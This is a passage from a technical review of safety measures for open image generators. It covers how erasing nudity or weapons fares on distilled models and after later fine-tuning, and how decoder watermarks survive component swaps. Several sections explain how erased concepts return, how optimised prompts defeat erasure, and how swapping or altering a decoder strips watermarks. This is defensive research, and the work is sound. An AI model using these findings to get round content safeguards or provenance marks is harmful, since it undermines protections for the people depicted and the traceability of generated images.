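Ziv and Sharif conclude that erasure is markedly less effective on students, but part of the difference comes from the students' higher starting rates. ESD lowered the NudeNet rate by 16 percentage points on SD3.5 Large and 17 on Turbo, while its effect on the safety checker's rate shrank from 15 points to 10. EraseAnything is the clearest failure, lowering the rate by 9.5 points on the teacher and 2.4 on Turbo. UCE lowered the rate slightly more on both students than on their teachers, but its effect was weak on every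 model.

FLUX Schnell, a popular four-step model, departs from the pattern in that its unsafe rate without erasure was 23.48%, slightly below FLUX Dev's. Its developer has not disclosed its teacher, and FLUX Dev is distilled from a closed model, FLUX Pro, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of distillation. Ziv and Sharif leave Schnell out of their comparison of teachers and students. Schnell is still good evidence that erasure can be weak on a fast model. After ESD, its unsafe rate was 17.88%, compared with 5.72% for FLUX Dev, and a higher starting rate can't explain the difference.

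The number of sampling steps can affect the unsafe rate even when the weights stay the same. When Ziv and Sharif cut FLUX Dev from 50 steps to 16, the unsafe rate rose from 25.62% to 28.08% without erasure and from 8.16% to 10.00% with EraseAnything. When they cut SD3.5 Large from 28 steps to 16, the rate rose by only 0.6 points without erasure and 0.4 points with ESD, which could be noise. Users can change the step count with a single setting, so a test at the default count does not cover every use of the same weights.

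### Three orders of work

An owner who wants a fast model without nudity can combine erasure and distillation in three ways.

- Erase, then distill: the developer erases nudity from the teacher and trains a student to imitate the result. This requires the teacher's weights and a new distillation run for each erased concept.
- Distill, then erase: the developer applies the erasure to the finished student. This requires only the student, so anyone can do it with a released model. All the student results in the table come from this order.
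- Load the teacher's adapter: the developer trains an erasure LoRA on the teacher and adds the file to the student. This requires access to the teacher and an identical architecture, but no training on the student.

Loading the teacher's adapter follows an idea from *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota and Bau, 2025). They trained LoRA adapters on Stable Diffusion XL for attributes such as age and styles such as watercolour, then loaded them into four of its distilled students. They measured how much each adapter changed an image's CLIP score. Across the six attributes and styles and the four students, the change was between 71% and 170% of the change on the teacher. They did not test erasure. A drop to 71% may be acceptable for a watercolour effect, but a similar loss in an erasure adapter could leave many unsafe images.

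Ziv and Sharif tried three orders with EraseAnything. On both students, applying the teacher's adapter came closer to the erased teacher's unsafe rate than any other order they tried, but no order matched it. They tried all three only on FLUX SCFM, because repeating the adversarial distillation behind SD3.5 Turbo would have taken too much computing power.

The adapter moved to a new backbone without training and kept much of its effect. Lyu and colleagues claimed the same kind of transfer for SPM, but it is better measured here, though only for one erasure method, one concept and two students. The ranking also suggests that the students can suppress nudity, and that part of the difficulty comes from training the erasure on a student.

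### Why training an erasure on a student goes wrong

Ziv and Sharif tested whether training for speed and training for erasure push the weights in opposite directions. They computed the gradients of the distillation loss and the ESD loss for the same LoRA parameters and measured the cosine of the angle between them, where −1 would mean direct opposition and 0 would mean no relation. The average cosine stayed within 0.016 of zero at every noise level for both FLUX Dev and SD3.5 Large. This rules out a direct conflict for the lighter distillation method during the first eighth of its training. The adversarial method required too much computation to test in this way.

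Students might instead be more fragile. Ziv and Sharif added small random changes to the latent or the weights and divided the resulting change in the predicted velocity by the size of the disturbance. For the latent, the measure is

max_i ‖ v(z + δ_i) − v(z) ‖ / ‖ δ_i ‖

over several random disturbances δ_i, averaged over 500 images.

| Comparison | Sensitivity to latent changes | Sensitivity to weight changes |
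|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo relative to SD3.5 Large | 1.81 times | 2.32 times |
| FLUX Schnell relative to FLUX Dev | 4.78 times | 4.37 times |
| FLUX SCFM relative to FLUX Dev | 1.01 times | 1.07 times |

The two aggressively distilled models are thus about two to five times as sensitive, especially near the start of generation, when the latent is almost pure noise. An erasure that modestly changes the weights could disturb their output much more than a teacher's. But fragility can't be the whole explanation, because EraseAnything still left twice as many unsafe images on FLUX SCFM, which is no more fragile than its teacher.

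The remaining possible cause is the concept direction in the ESD loss, δ = v(z, c) − v(z, ∅). At the start of training the edited and frozen copies are identical, so the loss equals ‖(η + 1)δ‖² and the update pushes directly against δ. Erasure runs often last only 100 to 200 steps, so the starting direction matters throughout.

Distillation alters this direction through guidance. To follow a prompt more closely, many full-step models compute one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerate the difference:

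v_guided = v(z, ∅) + ω ( v(z, c) − v(z, ∅) )

A distilled student such as SD3.5 Turbo is trained to produce the guided result in one pass, so its prediction for a prompt is already amplified by the guidance scale ω. Its prediction for an empty prompt isn't trained directly and drifts as the shared weights change. Subtracting the empty-prompt prediction from the prompted one therefore isolates the concept less cleanly.

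Ziv and Sharif measured δ for nudity on 1,000 noisy versions of real images. SD3.5 Turbo's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.30 with its teacher's and was 1.2 to 3.9 times as long. FLUX Schnell's had a similarity of 0.07 with FLUX Dev's and was about two to five times as long. FLUX SCFM's direction again differed less, with a similarity of 0.64 and 1.4 times the length.

Ziv and Sharif name built-in guidance as a main cause, but their evidence is much better for the change in δ's length than for its rotation. FLUX Dev accepts the guidance strength as an input, so they could vary it alone. Raising it from 1.0 to 3.5 made δ 3.6 times as long but moved its similarity to FLUX Schnell's direction only from 0.055 to 0.068. Most of the rotation must then come from something else, perhaps drift in the prediction for the empty prompt or, for Schnell, a different teacher. When they switched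 guidance off to remove the exaggeration while training EraseAnything on FLUX SCFM, the unsafe rate rose from 16.28% to 26.34%. They call their analysis diagnostic and leave the full causal explanation open.

The teacher's adapter may have worked best because it learned from the teacher's own concept direction, before distillation distorted it.

### DICE, an erasure method for students

DICE, short for Distillation-Integrated Concept Erasure, trains a LoRA adapter directly on the finished student. Its loss has three parts:

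L_DICE = L_ESD + λ₁ L_attn + λ₂ L_gen

The ESD term stays. L_attn, borrowed from EraseAnything, reduces the attention that the backbone gives to the word for the concept. It doesn't depend on the distorted direction δ. L_gen keeps the edited student close to the original student:

L_gen = ‖ v_θ(z, c, t) − v_θ*(z, c, t) ‖²

This term is zero at the start and grows only as the erasure changes the student's predictions. The usual flow-matching target would be a poor substitute, because a distilled student doesn't match it even before the edit. Training towards it would pull the student away from what it learned during distillation.

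DICE also changes the latents used in training. Earlier methods take them from the student's own denoising run. With very few steps, most of these latents are close to pure noise, where the student is most fragile and δ most distorted. DICE has the frozen student generate a finished latent x₀ for the concept prompt, then mixes it with random noise x₁:

z = x₀ + σ(x₁ − x₀)

Training draws the noise level σ uniformly between 0 and 1, so it covers the whole path between noise and image. A run takes 100 steps and about five minutes on one high-end GPU.

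The table gives the unsafe rates by NudeNet and the quality of harmless pictures by HPSv2, a score trained on human preferences.

| Student | No erasure | Best earlier method | DICE | HPSv2 before and after DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo | 32.32% | 15.04% (ESD) | 3.24% | 0.2874, then 0.2830 |
| FLUX Schnell | 23.48% | 16.08% (EraseAnything) | 4.56% | 0.2909, then 0.2887 |
| FLUX SCFM | 32.82% | 8.42% (ESD) | 5.26% | 0.2781, then 0.2774 |

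By this detector, both students with known teachers are safer with DICE than their teachers are with ESD. However, the safety checker still flags 43.08% of images from SD3.5 Turbo with DICE, compared with 38.88% from its teacher with ESD. The detectors respond to different things and no people checked the images, so it is uncertain whether DICE closes the gap with the teachers. There is stronger evidence that DICE works better than earlier methods on the same student, because it does so on both detectors for all three models. DICE also gave the lowest rates for violence on all three.

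Image quality drops slightly when the student generates in four steps and more when it generates in one. On SD3.5 Turbo, the one-step quality score fell by 5%, from 0.2551 to 0.2425. Removing L_gen from the method raised Turbo's unsafe rate from 3.24% to 12.54%. Using latents from the student's own run lowered the unsafe rate slightly, from 3.24% to 2.66%, but the four-step quality score dropped to 0.2652 and the images visibly deteriorated.

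Generating several images per prompt reveals more of the unsafe content that remains after erasure. With five images per prompt, NudeNet found at least one unsafe image for 12% of prompts on Turbo, 17% on Schnell and 19% on FLUX SCFM. Prompts optimised to defeat erasure still succeeded often, though less often than against earlier methods. On the milder I2P prompts, DICE had no advantage over ESD on FLUX SCFM (1.84% against 1.75%).

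DICE is a repair made after the swap, which lets the owner of a new student model erase concepts again efficiently. Ziv and Sharif did not test whether a DICE adapter works on any other model.

### Backbones with a different architecture

Students share their teachers' architecture. When the new backbone has a different architecture, an old adapter may not fit, and the training recipe can fail too. In *Z-Erase*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that applying ESD or EraseAnything in the usual way to Z-Image Turbo turned its pictures into noise. Z-Image Turbo is a six-billion-parameter generator whose backbone processes text and image tokens as a single sequence.

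The cause is a set of shared weights. In FLUX, text and image tokens have separate matrices for computing queries, keys and values in much of the backbone. In Z-Image, both kinds of token use the same ones. A change ΔW that weakens the word "nude" therefore also alters every image token. Jiang and colleagues solved this by applying the change to text tokens only:

H′_img = H_img W
H′_txt = H_txt (W + ΔW)

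H_img and H_txt are the vectors for the image and text tokens before the layer, and H′ marks the result. With this restriction, the older methods worked again, but only modestly. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet made 649 detections on the original model, 362 after ESD and 294 after EraseAnything. The full Z-Erase method also raises the weight on preserving other content whenever training damages that content beyond a set tolerance. It reduced detections to 161, while FID rose only from 26.33 to 26.46, compared with 31.96 for ESD.

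EraseAnything has almost no effect on SD3.5 Turbo, but the model still produces good pictures. This failure is more troublesome for an owner than a collapse into noise, which is easy to notice.

A developer can also avoid the backbone altogether. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, compute a safety vector in a language model and carry it over to the text encoder of an image generator. They take 1,000 pairs of similar prompts, one safe and one unsafe, and average the difference between their internal representations. They then run harmless prompts through both the language model and the target encoder and fit a simple mapping T between the two sets of representations. T converts the safety vector v_s into a direction in the encoder's space, and after rescaling its length they add the result v_t to every token's representation h:

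ĥ = h + αv_t

where α sets the strength. The step that fits the mapping requires no unsafe material for the new generator. Poppi and colleagues tested vectors from three language models on FLUX Schnell, FLUX Dev, Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo. The transferred vectors lowered the attack success rate about as much as vectors computed directly on each target with unsafe prompts, at a similar cost in image quality. The method reaches across architectures that would defeat an SPM or a LoRA file, but the owner has to fit a new mapping for each new text encoder.

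## Adding fine-tunes and LoRAs to an image model after erasure

Further training can undo a concept erasure even if the owner keeps the same backbone. People often customise an image generator by training it a little more, for example on photos of their dog, and this can bring back an erased concept unrelated to dogs. *Erased but Recoverable* uses the term "erasure persistence" for an erasure's ability to withstand such training.

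The tests repeatedly use DreamBooth, Custom Diffusion and LoRA to customise models. DreamBooth fine-tunes the backbone on a few photos of a subject and ties the subject to a rare token, as in "a photo of sks dog". Custom Diffusion also links a new subject to a word, but it changes fewer weights.

LoRA leaves the erased model's stored weights W unchanged, but the backbone generates images using W + BA, so the adapter can cancel part of the erasure. Removing the adapter restores the full erasure. After DreamBooth, the owner needs a copy of the old backbone to restore the erasure.

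### Erasing guns and adding a dog

Jun Li, Lizhi Xiong and colleagues ran the main experiment in *Erased but Recoverable* on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They erased the concept "gun" with seven methods, including their own, SHACE. They then customised each erased model on four reference photos of a dog for 200 training steps. They gave the customised models prompts such as "A revolver displayed in a museum" and used a CLIP-based classifier to check the pictures for guns.

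The table shows the attack success rate for these plain prompts and UDA, a harder measure of the success rate after an optimiser has adjusted the prompts to defeat the erasure. The Co-Erasing method learns the unwanted concept from images as well as text.

| Erasure method | Plain prompts, before | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | Optimised prompts, before | After DreamBooth | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
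| ESD | 2% | 24% | 6% | 20% | 51% | 60% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 10% | 36% | 48% | 42% |
| SPM | 22% | 24% | 26% | 60% | 68% | 66% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 14% | 10% | 48% | 40% |

Before the model is fine-tuned on a dog, ESD appears to erase guns almost perfectly. After DreamBooth, about a quarter of the plain prompts produce a gun. LoRA seems to do much less damage, at 6%, but the rate for optimised prompts triples, so a test with plain prompts alone would miss most of the damage. However, the rate for P4D, which optimises prompts in a different way, falls from 47% to 24% for ESD after DreamBooth.

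Most of the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts per test. ESD's rise from 2% to 6% could then be only two extra pictures, which may be noise. The rise from 2% to 24% is far too large to be noise.

SPM, the small eraser in a separate file, starts much weaker than ESD but changes little after fine-tuning. It lets through 22% of plain prompts at first, 24% after DreamBooth and 30% after Custom Diffusion. ESD also lets through 24% after DreamBooth, so the two are tied there, even though ESD looks better in a test of only the freshly erased models and SPM looks better in a comparison of only the change.

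Strong erasure therefore does not necessarily last, and a method whose effect does last may be of little use. The gun test has no result for an unerased model, so it is unclear how much SPM achieved in the first place.

The same contrast appears with other concepts. In the SHACE experiments on erasing nudity, the rate at which plain prompts produced detected nudity rose after DreamBooth fine-tuning from 2% to 30% for Co-Erasing and from 28% to 54% for UCE. The detector also counted exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so these rates cover more than most people would call nudity. For Van Gogh's style, the rate stayed at 2% for UCE and rose from 2% to 8% for ESD.

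In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found much larger losses when the new training images more closely resembled the erased concept. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. With ESD, the share of pictures in which a detector recognised the erased person rose from 14.4% to 95.0%. With EraseDiff, another erasure method based on fine-tuning, it rose from 0% to 69.3%. With UCE, it rose only from 0.1% to 0.4%.

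UCE can map a celebrity's name directly to a broader idea such as "a person". Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that this mapping makes the erasure durable. Such mapping suits concepts that depend on a particular word, but unsafe content rarely does. On prompts likely to produce violence, hate, harassment or self-harm, UCE's erasure was lasting but weak, with an unsafe rate of 64.9% before fine-tuning and 67.0% after.

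Owners customise models repeatedly. George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Unlearning* by fine-tuning erased models on ten concepts one after another, according to their supplementary material. They found that erased concepts returned even when the new prompts were general or unrelated.

An erased concept may return even when the user doesn't ask for it. In one of Suriyakumar and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuned model was prompted for an aeroplane and generated a car, one of the erased objects. This happened with four of the seven methods they tested, including UCE.

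### Why training on an unrelated subject matters

After erasure, the backbone's weights often still contain much of what it learned about a concept. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, examined ESD and UCE and concluded that both suppress a concept without fully removing it. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* similarly reports that many unlearning methods appear to work mainly because the last layer's features are no longer aligned with the classifier.

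Fine-tuning can then undo the suppression by accident. Let g_E be the gradient of a loss that is low when the concept is absent, and g_F the gradient of the loss for the new dog pictures. A small training step of size η changes the erasure loss by about

ΔL_E ≈ −η (g_F · g_E)

If the two gradients point partly in opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the erasure loss goes up. The step improves the model's images of the dog but weakens the erasure of the gun. The fine-tuning loss has no term for guns, so training does not avoid such steps.

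The same weights serve many subjects, so some overlap between erased and retained concepts is likely. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "skin", a harmless concept that an erased model keeps and that makes it easier for nudity to return.

Suriyakumar and colleagues worked this out exactly for a simplified, linear diffusion model. Suppose erasure has removed everything in a subspace C that represents the concept. Let P_C be the projection onto C. The part of the fine-tuning gradient that pushes back into C then satisfies

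‖P_C ∇L_t‖ ≥ 2 √(1 − α_t) √γ

Here α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as noise replaces the image, and γ measures the overlap between C and the directions of the fine-tuning gradients. A second bound covers how far the weights move. The same push moves them further in directions where the new training images vary little, because the loss is flatter there.

Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that any overlap between the fine-tuning directions and C makes some return of the erased concept inevitable. Their bound is narrower, because γ is the smallest overlap between any fine-tuning direction and C. If even one direction is at right angles to C, γ is zero and the bound no longer guarantees any return. They also leave open whether the result extends to nonlinear models, which include all the generators discussed here.

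### Stable attention heads and SHACE

*Erased but Recoverable* looks for the cause in the backbone's attention heads. Each attention layer has several heads, which run the attention operation in parallel with their own slices of the weight matrices. Fine-tuning changes some heads much less than others. After the SHACE team customised erased models, these stable heads produced outputs closer to those of the original, unerased model than other heads did.

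The team's explanation is that fine-tuning preserves and reuses the stable heads. If an erasure changes them, later training tends to pull their outputs back towards the pretrained state, and part of the concept returns. But the team compared the distances after fine-tuning, so a short distance could also mean that the erasure had barely changed those heads.

SHACE, short for Stable-Head-Aware Concept Erasure, tries to keep the erasure out of these heads. To find them, the team fine-tuned ordinary models on five subjects (a dog, a cat, a backpack, a toy car and a flower) with DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion. They saved the weights every 200 steps, up to step 1,000. For each head, they used principal component analysis to find the eight main directions of its output vectors. They then compared these directions before fine-tuning (U₀) and at checkpoint s (U_s):

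similarity = ‖U₀ᵀ U_s‖² / 8

The norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means the outputs still occupy the same subspace, and 0 means the subspaces are at right angles.

A head can keep its directions while its output grows or shrinks, so the team also measured the change in average output size, |log(m_s / m₀)|. The logarithm treats doubling and halving as equally large changes. The stability score combines both measures:

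score = lowest similarity + average similarity − fluctuation in similarity − (largest size change + fluctuation in size)

The lowest and largest values come from the worst fine-tuning run, so a head scores well only if it stays stable under all three methods.

SHACE protects the 30 cross-attention heads with the highest scores. It trains the backbone with a loss much like ESD's, but before each update it sets the gradients to zero for the protected heads' rows in the query, key and value matrices and for their columns in the matrix that combines the heads' outputs. The erasure therefore has to come from changes to the other heads.

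With SHACE, the success rate of plain gun prompts rose from 0% to 6% after DreamBooth and to 2% after LoRA or Custom Diffusion. For optimised prompts, it rose from 10% to 16–22%. Even after 600 DreamBooth steps, plain prompts succeeded only 8% of the time. The erased model could still learn the dog, and its pictures resembled the reference photos about as closely as those from an unerased model.

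The main test may favour SHACE because the dog was also one of the subjects used to choose the heads. The team therefore also customised the model on a person and on a vase, and the rate was 4% for each. The rate was also 4% with BOFT and LoHa, two fine-tuning methods that were not used to choose the heads.

To test the protection itself, the team repeated the erasure with different sets of protected heads and customised each model with DreamBooth.

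| Protected heads | Plain prompts, before and after | Optimised prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, then 34% | 4%, then 44% |
| 30 most stable (SHACE) | 0%, then 6% | 10%, then 16% |
| 30 chosen at random | 2%, then 4% | 34%, then 42% |
| 30 least stable | 0%, then 4% | 28%, then 38% |

Without masking, the rate for plain prompts rises from 0% to 34%, so protecting some heads helps. The choice of heads seems to matter much less, since protecting random heads, or even the least stable ones, keeps the rate at 4%.

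Choosing stable heads helps against optimised prompts, where SHACE ends at 16% and the alternatives at 42% and 38%. But most of that gap exists before any fine-tuning. DreamBooth adds 6 points with stable heads, 8 with random heads and 10 with the least stable ones, differences too small to interpret with so few prompts. The ablation is good evidence for restricting where an erasure can be applied, but it gives little support to the idea that stable heads bring the concept back.

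The masking can also be added to an existing method. With ESD, it limited the rise after DreamBooth to 10%, compared with 24% for ordinary ESD. Optimised prompts still succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 51% for ordinary ESD. An owner who moves to another backbone has to find the stable heads again, because they depend on the model's architecture and how it responds to fine-tuning. The team did this for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, with similar results.

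### Simulating the fine-tuning in advance

A developer can also prepare an erasure for later training by rehearsing that training. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, do this with a method called ResAlign. It minimises

L_harm(θ) + α R(θ) + β [ L_harm(θ_FT) − L_harm(θ) ]

θ stands for the erased weights and θ_FT for the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning. L_harm is low when the model is bad at producing harmful images, and R keeps its predictions for harmless prompts close to the original ones. The expression in square brackets is the harm that the model regains through fine-tuning.

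The difficulty is to calculate how a change in θ would affect θ_FT many training steps later. Doing this exactly would mean storing and differentiating through every step. Li and colleagues instead treat the fine-tuned weights as the solution of a simpler problem:

θ_FT ≈ argmin_θ′ [ L_FT(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / (2ρ) ]

The solution fits the new images, as measured by L_FT, but stays near the starting weights, with ρ controlling how far it can move. The minimum value of such an expression is called a Moreau envelope. Because the gradient is zero at the minimum, ResAlign can compute the required gradient from the final weights alone, in five short iterations. Training takes about one GPU-hour.

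Each simulation randomly picks its images and its settings, which include the learning rate, the number of steps (5 to 30), and whether to use LoRA or train all the weights. Most of the reduction in unsafe output came from this variety. Without simulation, the unsafe rate after fine-tuning was 22.7%. Simulating with fixed images and settings lowered it only to 18.3%, while varying the images lowered it to 3.2% and varying the settings as well lowered it to 1.9%.

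Li and colleagues erased sexual content from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained all the weights for 200 steps on harmless pictures from either DreamBench++ or DiffusionDB. The table gives the unsafe rate, as measured by NudeNet, on the sexual prompts in I2P. The rate before erasure was 36.0%.

| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
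| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

AdvUnlearn initially erases more than ESD, but it erases less after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, which shrinks its reduction from 34 percentage points to 6. Under the ten-point margin applied earlier to edited text encoders, only ResAlign of the three methods survives this fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues suggest that ResAlign works by finding a flat region of the harm loss. If fine-tuning shifts the weights by a small random amount, the expected rise in L_harm is proportional to the sum of its second derivatives. Penalising regained harm therefore favours weights where the loss curves little, so a small shift raises L_harm only slightly. Real fine-tuning doesn't move the weights at random, so this explanation is plausible but doesn't prove resilience.

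In its standard form, ResAlign can turn images generated from harmful or related prompts into distorted mosaics. Combining it with the ESD loss avoids the gradient-ascent objective behind these distortions, but the erasure is weaker. With this combination, the unsafe rate was 6.1% before fine-tuning and 11.8% with a LoRA trained on DiffusionDB.

The recipe also works on other backbones if the developer reruns it for each one. Li and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion XL and two community variants, AnythingXL and PonyDiffusion, and measured unsafe rates between 4.4% and 8.7% after LoRA fine-tuning.

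ResAlign did less well in another team's tests, but the results were still favourable. In the gun experiment in *Erased but Recoverable*, the rate with ResAlign rose after DreamBooth from 4% to 8% for plain prompts, but from 36% to 56% for optimised ones. In the nudity experiment, it rose from 12% to 14% for plain prompts and stayed at 38% for optimised ones.

Meta-unlearning, the method of Gao and colleagues, came earlier and also rehearses later training, but it rehearses training on the erased concept itself. It adds two main terms to an existing erasure loss:

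τ ‖g_C‖² + τζ (g_C · g_R)

Here g_C is the gradient for learning the erased concept, g_R is the gradient for the harmless concepts the model should keep, τ is the size of the simulated step, and ζ is a weight. The first term makes g_C small, so the concept returns more slowly. The second term makes the two gradients conflict, so that learning the erased concept damages related harmless ones. Gao and colleagues call this damage self-destruction, and it didn't occur in their sample images after harmless fine-tuning.

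Meta-unlearning also helped when the fine-tuning images were harmless. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on such images for 300 steps. With one variant of ESD, the share of nude images rose from 6.3% to 14.8% without meta-unlearning and from 0% to 4.2% with it. With UCE, the share rose from 16.9% to 26.8% without meta-unlearning and from 1.4% to 4.2% with it. Part of the benefit comes from stronger initial erasure, but the increase after fine-tuning was also smaller.

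In Li and colleagues' own comparison, models treated with meta-unlearning had unsafe rates of 11.3% after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and 15.2% after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, well above ResAlign's. They think this is partly because meta-unlearning simulates fine-tuning with fixed data and settings, which is consistent with their finding that variety matters.

*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that meta-unlearning needs a lot of memory and computation, and proposes a defence that a developer adds after erasure. The method collects the internal activations for harmless concepts that look like the erased one. It then restricts weight updates to directions at right angles to those activations, to block the easiest routes for the erased features to return.

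### Training on the erased concept itself

None of these defences is certain to withstand training on the erased concept, as their developers concede. *Erased but Recoverable* states that neither SHACE nor other erasures stored in a model's weights have a general guarantee against such training. Li and colleagues suspect that perfect resistance is impossible, because a model that can learn a new subject from a few pictures can relearn an erased one in the same way. In tests, meta-unlearning slowed the concept's return but didn't stop it, and *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) found its own method and earlier ones similarly vulnerable.

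This limit can also affect well-meaning users, because a large training set may contain some unsafe images by accident. When Li and colleagues mixed unsafe images into harmless datasets, every method became less effective as the share of unsafe images grew, though ResAlign declined the least.

The SHACE paper suggests that reliable erasure may need safety constraints that stay in force throughout later training. A company that customises models on its own servers could impose such constraints, but the publisher of a downloadable model has no control over how other people train it.

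## Watermarks in the decoder and filters on the output

DreamBooth, LoRA adapters and few-step distillation mostly change a generator's backbone. They usually leave the decoder and the output filter unchanged, so customisation doesn't damage safety measures there as it does concept erasure. A watermark lets someone trace a harmful picture to its source, and a filter blocks the picture after it has been generated, but neither stops the generator from making it, as erasure is meant to do.

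The original open-source release of Stable Diffusion added its watermark in a separate step after generation, so any pipeline without that step produced unmarked pictures. A watermark in the decoder avoids this weakness, because every picture has to pass through the decoder.

### How Stable Signature marks the decoder

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, fine-tuned a decoder so that every picture it produces contains the same hidden 48-bit signature.

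Fernandez and colleagues first trained a network, the extractor, to read such signatures. A helper network hid a random message in an image by adding a faint pattern. A random edit, such as a crop or JPEG compression, then altered the image, and the extractor had to recover the message. After training, they kept only the extractor and adjusted it so that its output bits for unmarked images behave like independent coin tosses.

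The next step turns the ordinary decoder D into a marked decoder D_m. The generator's own image encoder compresses a training image into a latent z, D_m turns z back into a picture, and the extractor W reads the picture. The loss is

L = BCE(σ(W(D_m(z))), m) + λ d(D_m(z), D(z))

The binary cross-entropy, BCE, penalises bits that differ from the signature m, and σ converts the extractor's outputs into probabilities. The distance d measures how visibly the picture differs from the original decoder's output, and λ is normally 2. Fine-tuning takes 100 steps with four images each, or about one minute on a single GPU.

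To test a picture, the provider runs the extractor and counts the bits that match the signature. Each bit of an unmarked image matches with probability ½, so the chance of at least τ matches is

P(M ≥ τ) = Σ C(48, i) / 2⁴⁸, summed from i = τ to 48

With a threshold of 41 matches, the test would wrongly flag about three unmarked images in ten million.

Fernandez and colleagues detected 99% of unmodified pictures at a stricter threshold of one false alarm per billion images. They detected 84% after cropping to a tenth of the picture, and 65% after cropping, brightening and JPEG compression combined. They calculated the false-alarm rate from the formula because measuring it would take billions of images. The mark had almost no effect on FID.

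A provider can also give each customer a decoder with a different signature. With 100,000 customers, the extracted bits would identify the right customer for an estimated 98% of unmodified pictures. This estimate is extrapolated from 1,000 marked models.

### Swapping the parts around a marked decoder

The loss does not depend on the backbone, because the latents come from real images that the encoder has compressed. The watermark should therefore survive a swap to any backbone that uses the same decoder. *Stable Signature* (2023), Meta's blog post announcing the method, makes this argument for DreamBooth, ControlNet and textual inversion, which customise a generator without changing its decoder.

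Some measurements support this argument from the pipeline's structure. Fernandez and colleagues tried the method on several tasks with different diffusion models. The extractor read 99% of the bits correctly for text-to-image generation and image editing, and 98% for upscaling. When they replaced only part of an existing photo with generated content, accuracy fell to 89%. The task changed along with the model, so these tests don't isolate the effect of a new backbone.

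Replacing the decoder removes the watermark. Hugging Face gives an example of such a swap, in which Stable Diffusion XL gets a community autoencoder for running at low numerical precision. The new decoder would produce normal pictures, so the owner would notice the loss only by running the watermark extractor. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stable Signature is Unstable* that altering a marked decoder can also remove the watermark.

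Even a mark that survives can mislead, because it identifies the decoder and not the backbone. Lens and MOSS-Image have different backbones but share the FLUX.2 autoencoder. If the autoencoder's developer had put a signature in the decoder, pictures from both generators would contain it, and so would a real photo that someone compressed and decoded with the same autoencoder. A provider who wants to trace pictures to a particular backbone needs a mark that depends on the backbone. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, includes a method that fine-tunes the denoising network instead of the decoder. That method's mark should survive a decoder swap better but would disappear if the backbone were replaced.

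### LaWa and one decoder for many users

Stable Signature needs a new decoder for every signature, which is impractical for a service with millions of users. Rezaei, Akbari and colleagues (2024), in *LaWa*, made the message an input instead. They froze the decoder and added small modules before its upsampling steps, the points at which it doubles the picture's height and width. Each module changes the features zᵢ at its step to

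zᵢ + Wᵢ(zᵢ, m)

where m is the user's message and Wᵢ is the module. The module turns the message into a small block of numbers and repeats the block across the whole picture. A cropped picture can then still contain complete copies. A separate network reads the message from the finished picture.

Rezaei and colleagues compared 48-bit versions of both methods on 1,000 prompts. On average across unmodified and edited pictures, LaWa's reader recovered 97% of the bits and Stable Signature's recovered 92%. For pictures rotated by 15 degrees, the figures were 96% and 81%. LaWa adds about one millisecond per picture.

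LaWa should tolerate a backbone swap for the same reason as Stable Signature. But its modules are trained for the internal features of one decoder, so an owner who installs a different decoder would have to train new modules.

LaWa also has a mode for finished pictures that gives such an owner an alternative. The old autoencoder compresses the picture x into z, then decodes z with and without the modules. The difference between the two results is the watermark, which the system adds to the picture:

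x + D_w(z) − D(z)

Here D_w is the decoder with the modules. This mode also works on ordinary photos, so it doesn't matter which generator or decoder made the picture. In the same test it again recovered 97% of the bits, and it took 34 milliseconds per picture. But the watermark is then a separate step again, which an operator can leave out.

### Marks in the latent and in the starting noise

*A Training-Free Plug-and-Play Watermark Framework for Stable Diffusion* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes MarkPlugger, a method that adds the watermark between the backbone and the decoder. The watermark is a small black-and-white image that shows the prompt, a user number and the time as text. A network compresses this image to the height and width of the latent. After the last denoising step, the system multiplies the compressed image by 0.05 and adds it to one of the latent's four channels.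 The ordinary decoder then produces the picture, and another network recovers the watermark from the picture.

The team trained these two networks with the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.1, without the backbone, and used them unchanged in versions 1.4 and 1.5. The correlation between the original and recovered watermarks was 96.2% on version 1.1, 97.1% on 1.4 and 96.8% on 1.5. About one character in seven of the recovered text was wrong on all three versions, so recovery was about as accurate after the upgrade as before. These versions differ mainly in how long their developers trained the backbone, so the test gives little information about how the networks would perform with a new decoder.

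When the team added this watermark earlier, either to the starting noise or partway through denoising, the pictures collapsed and it could not recover the watermark.

Other methods can mark the starting noise because they keep it close to the noise the backbone was trained on. Tree-Ring, from 2023, places a pattern in the noise. To detect it, the provider encodes the finished picture as a latent and runs the denoising process backwards to estimate its starting noise. The method changes no component's weights. However, Rezaei and colleagues note that Tree-Ring can't store a chosen string of bits, works only with deterministic sampling, and relies on an estimate that is sometimes wrong for prompted images.

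The table gives the expected effect of each swap. Only the MarkPlugger entry for a new backbone comes from a direct test of a swap.

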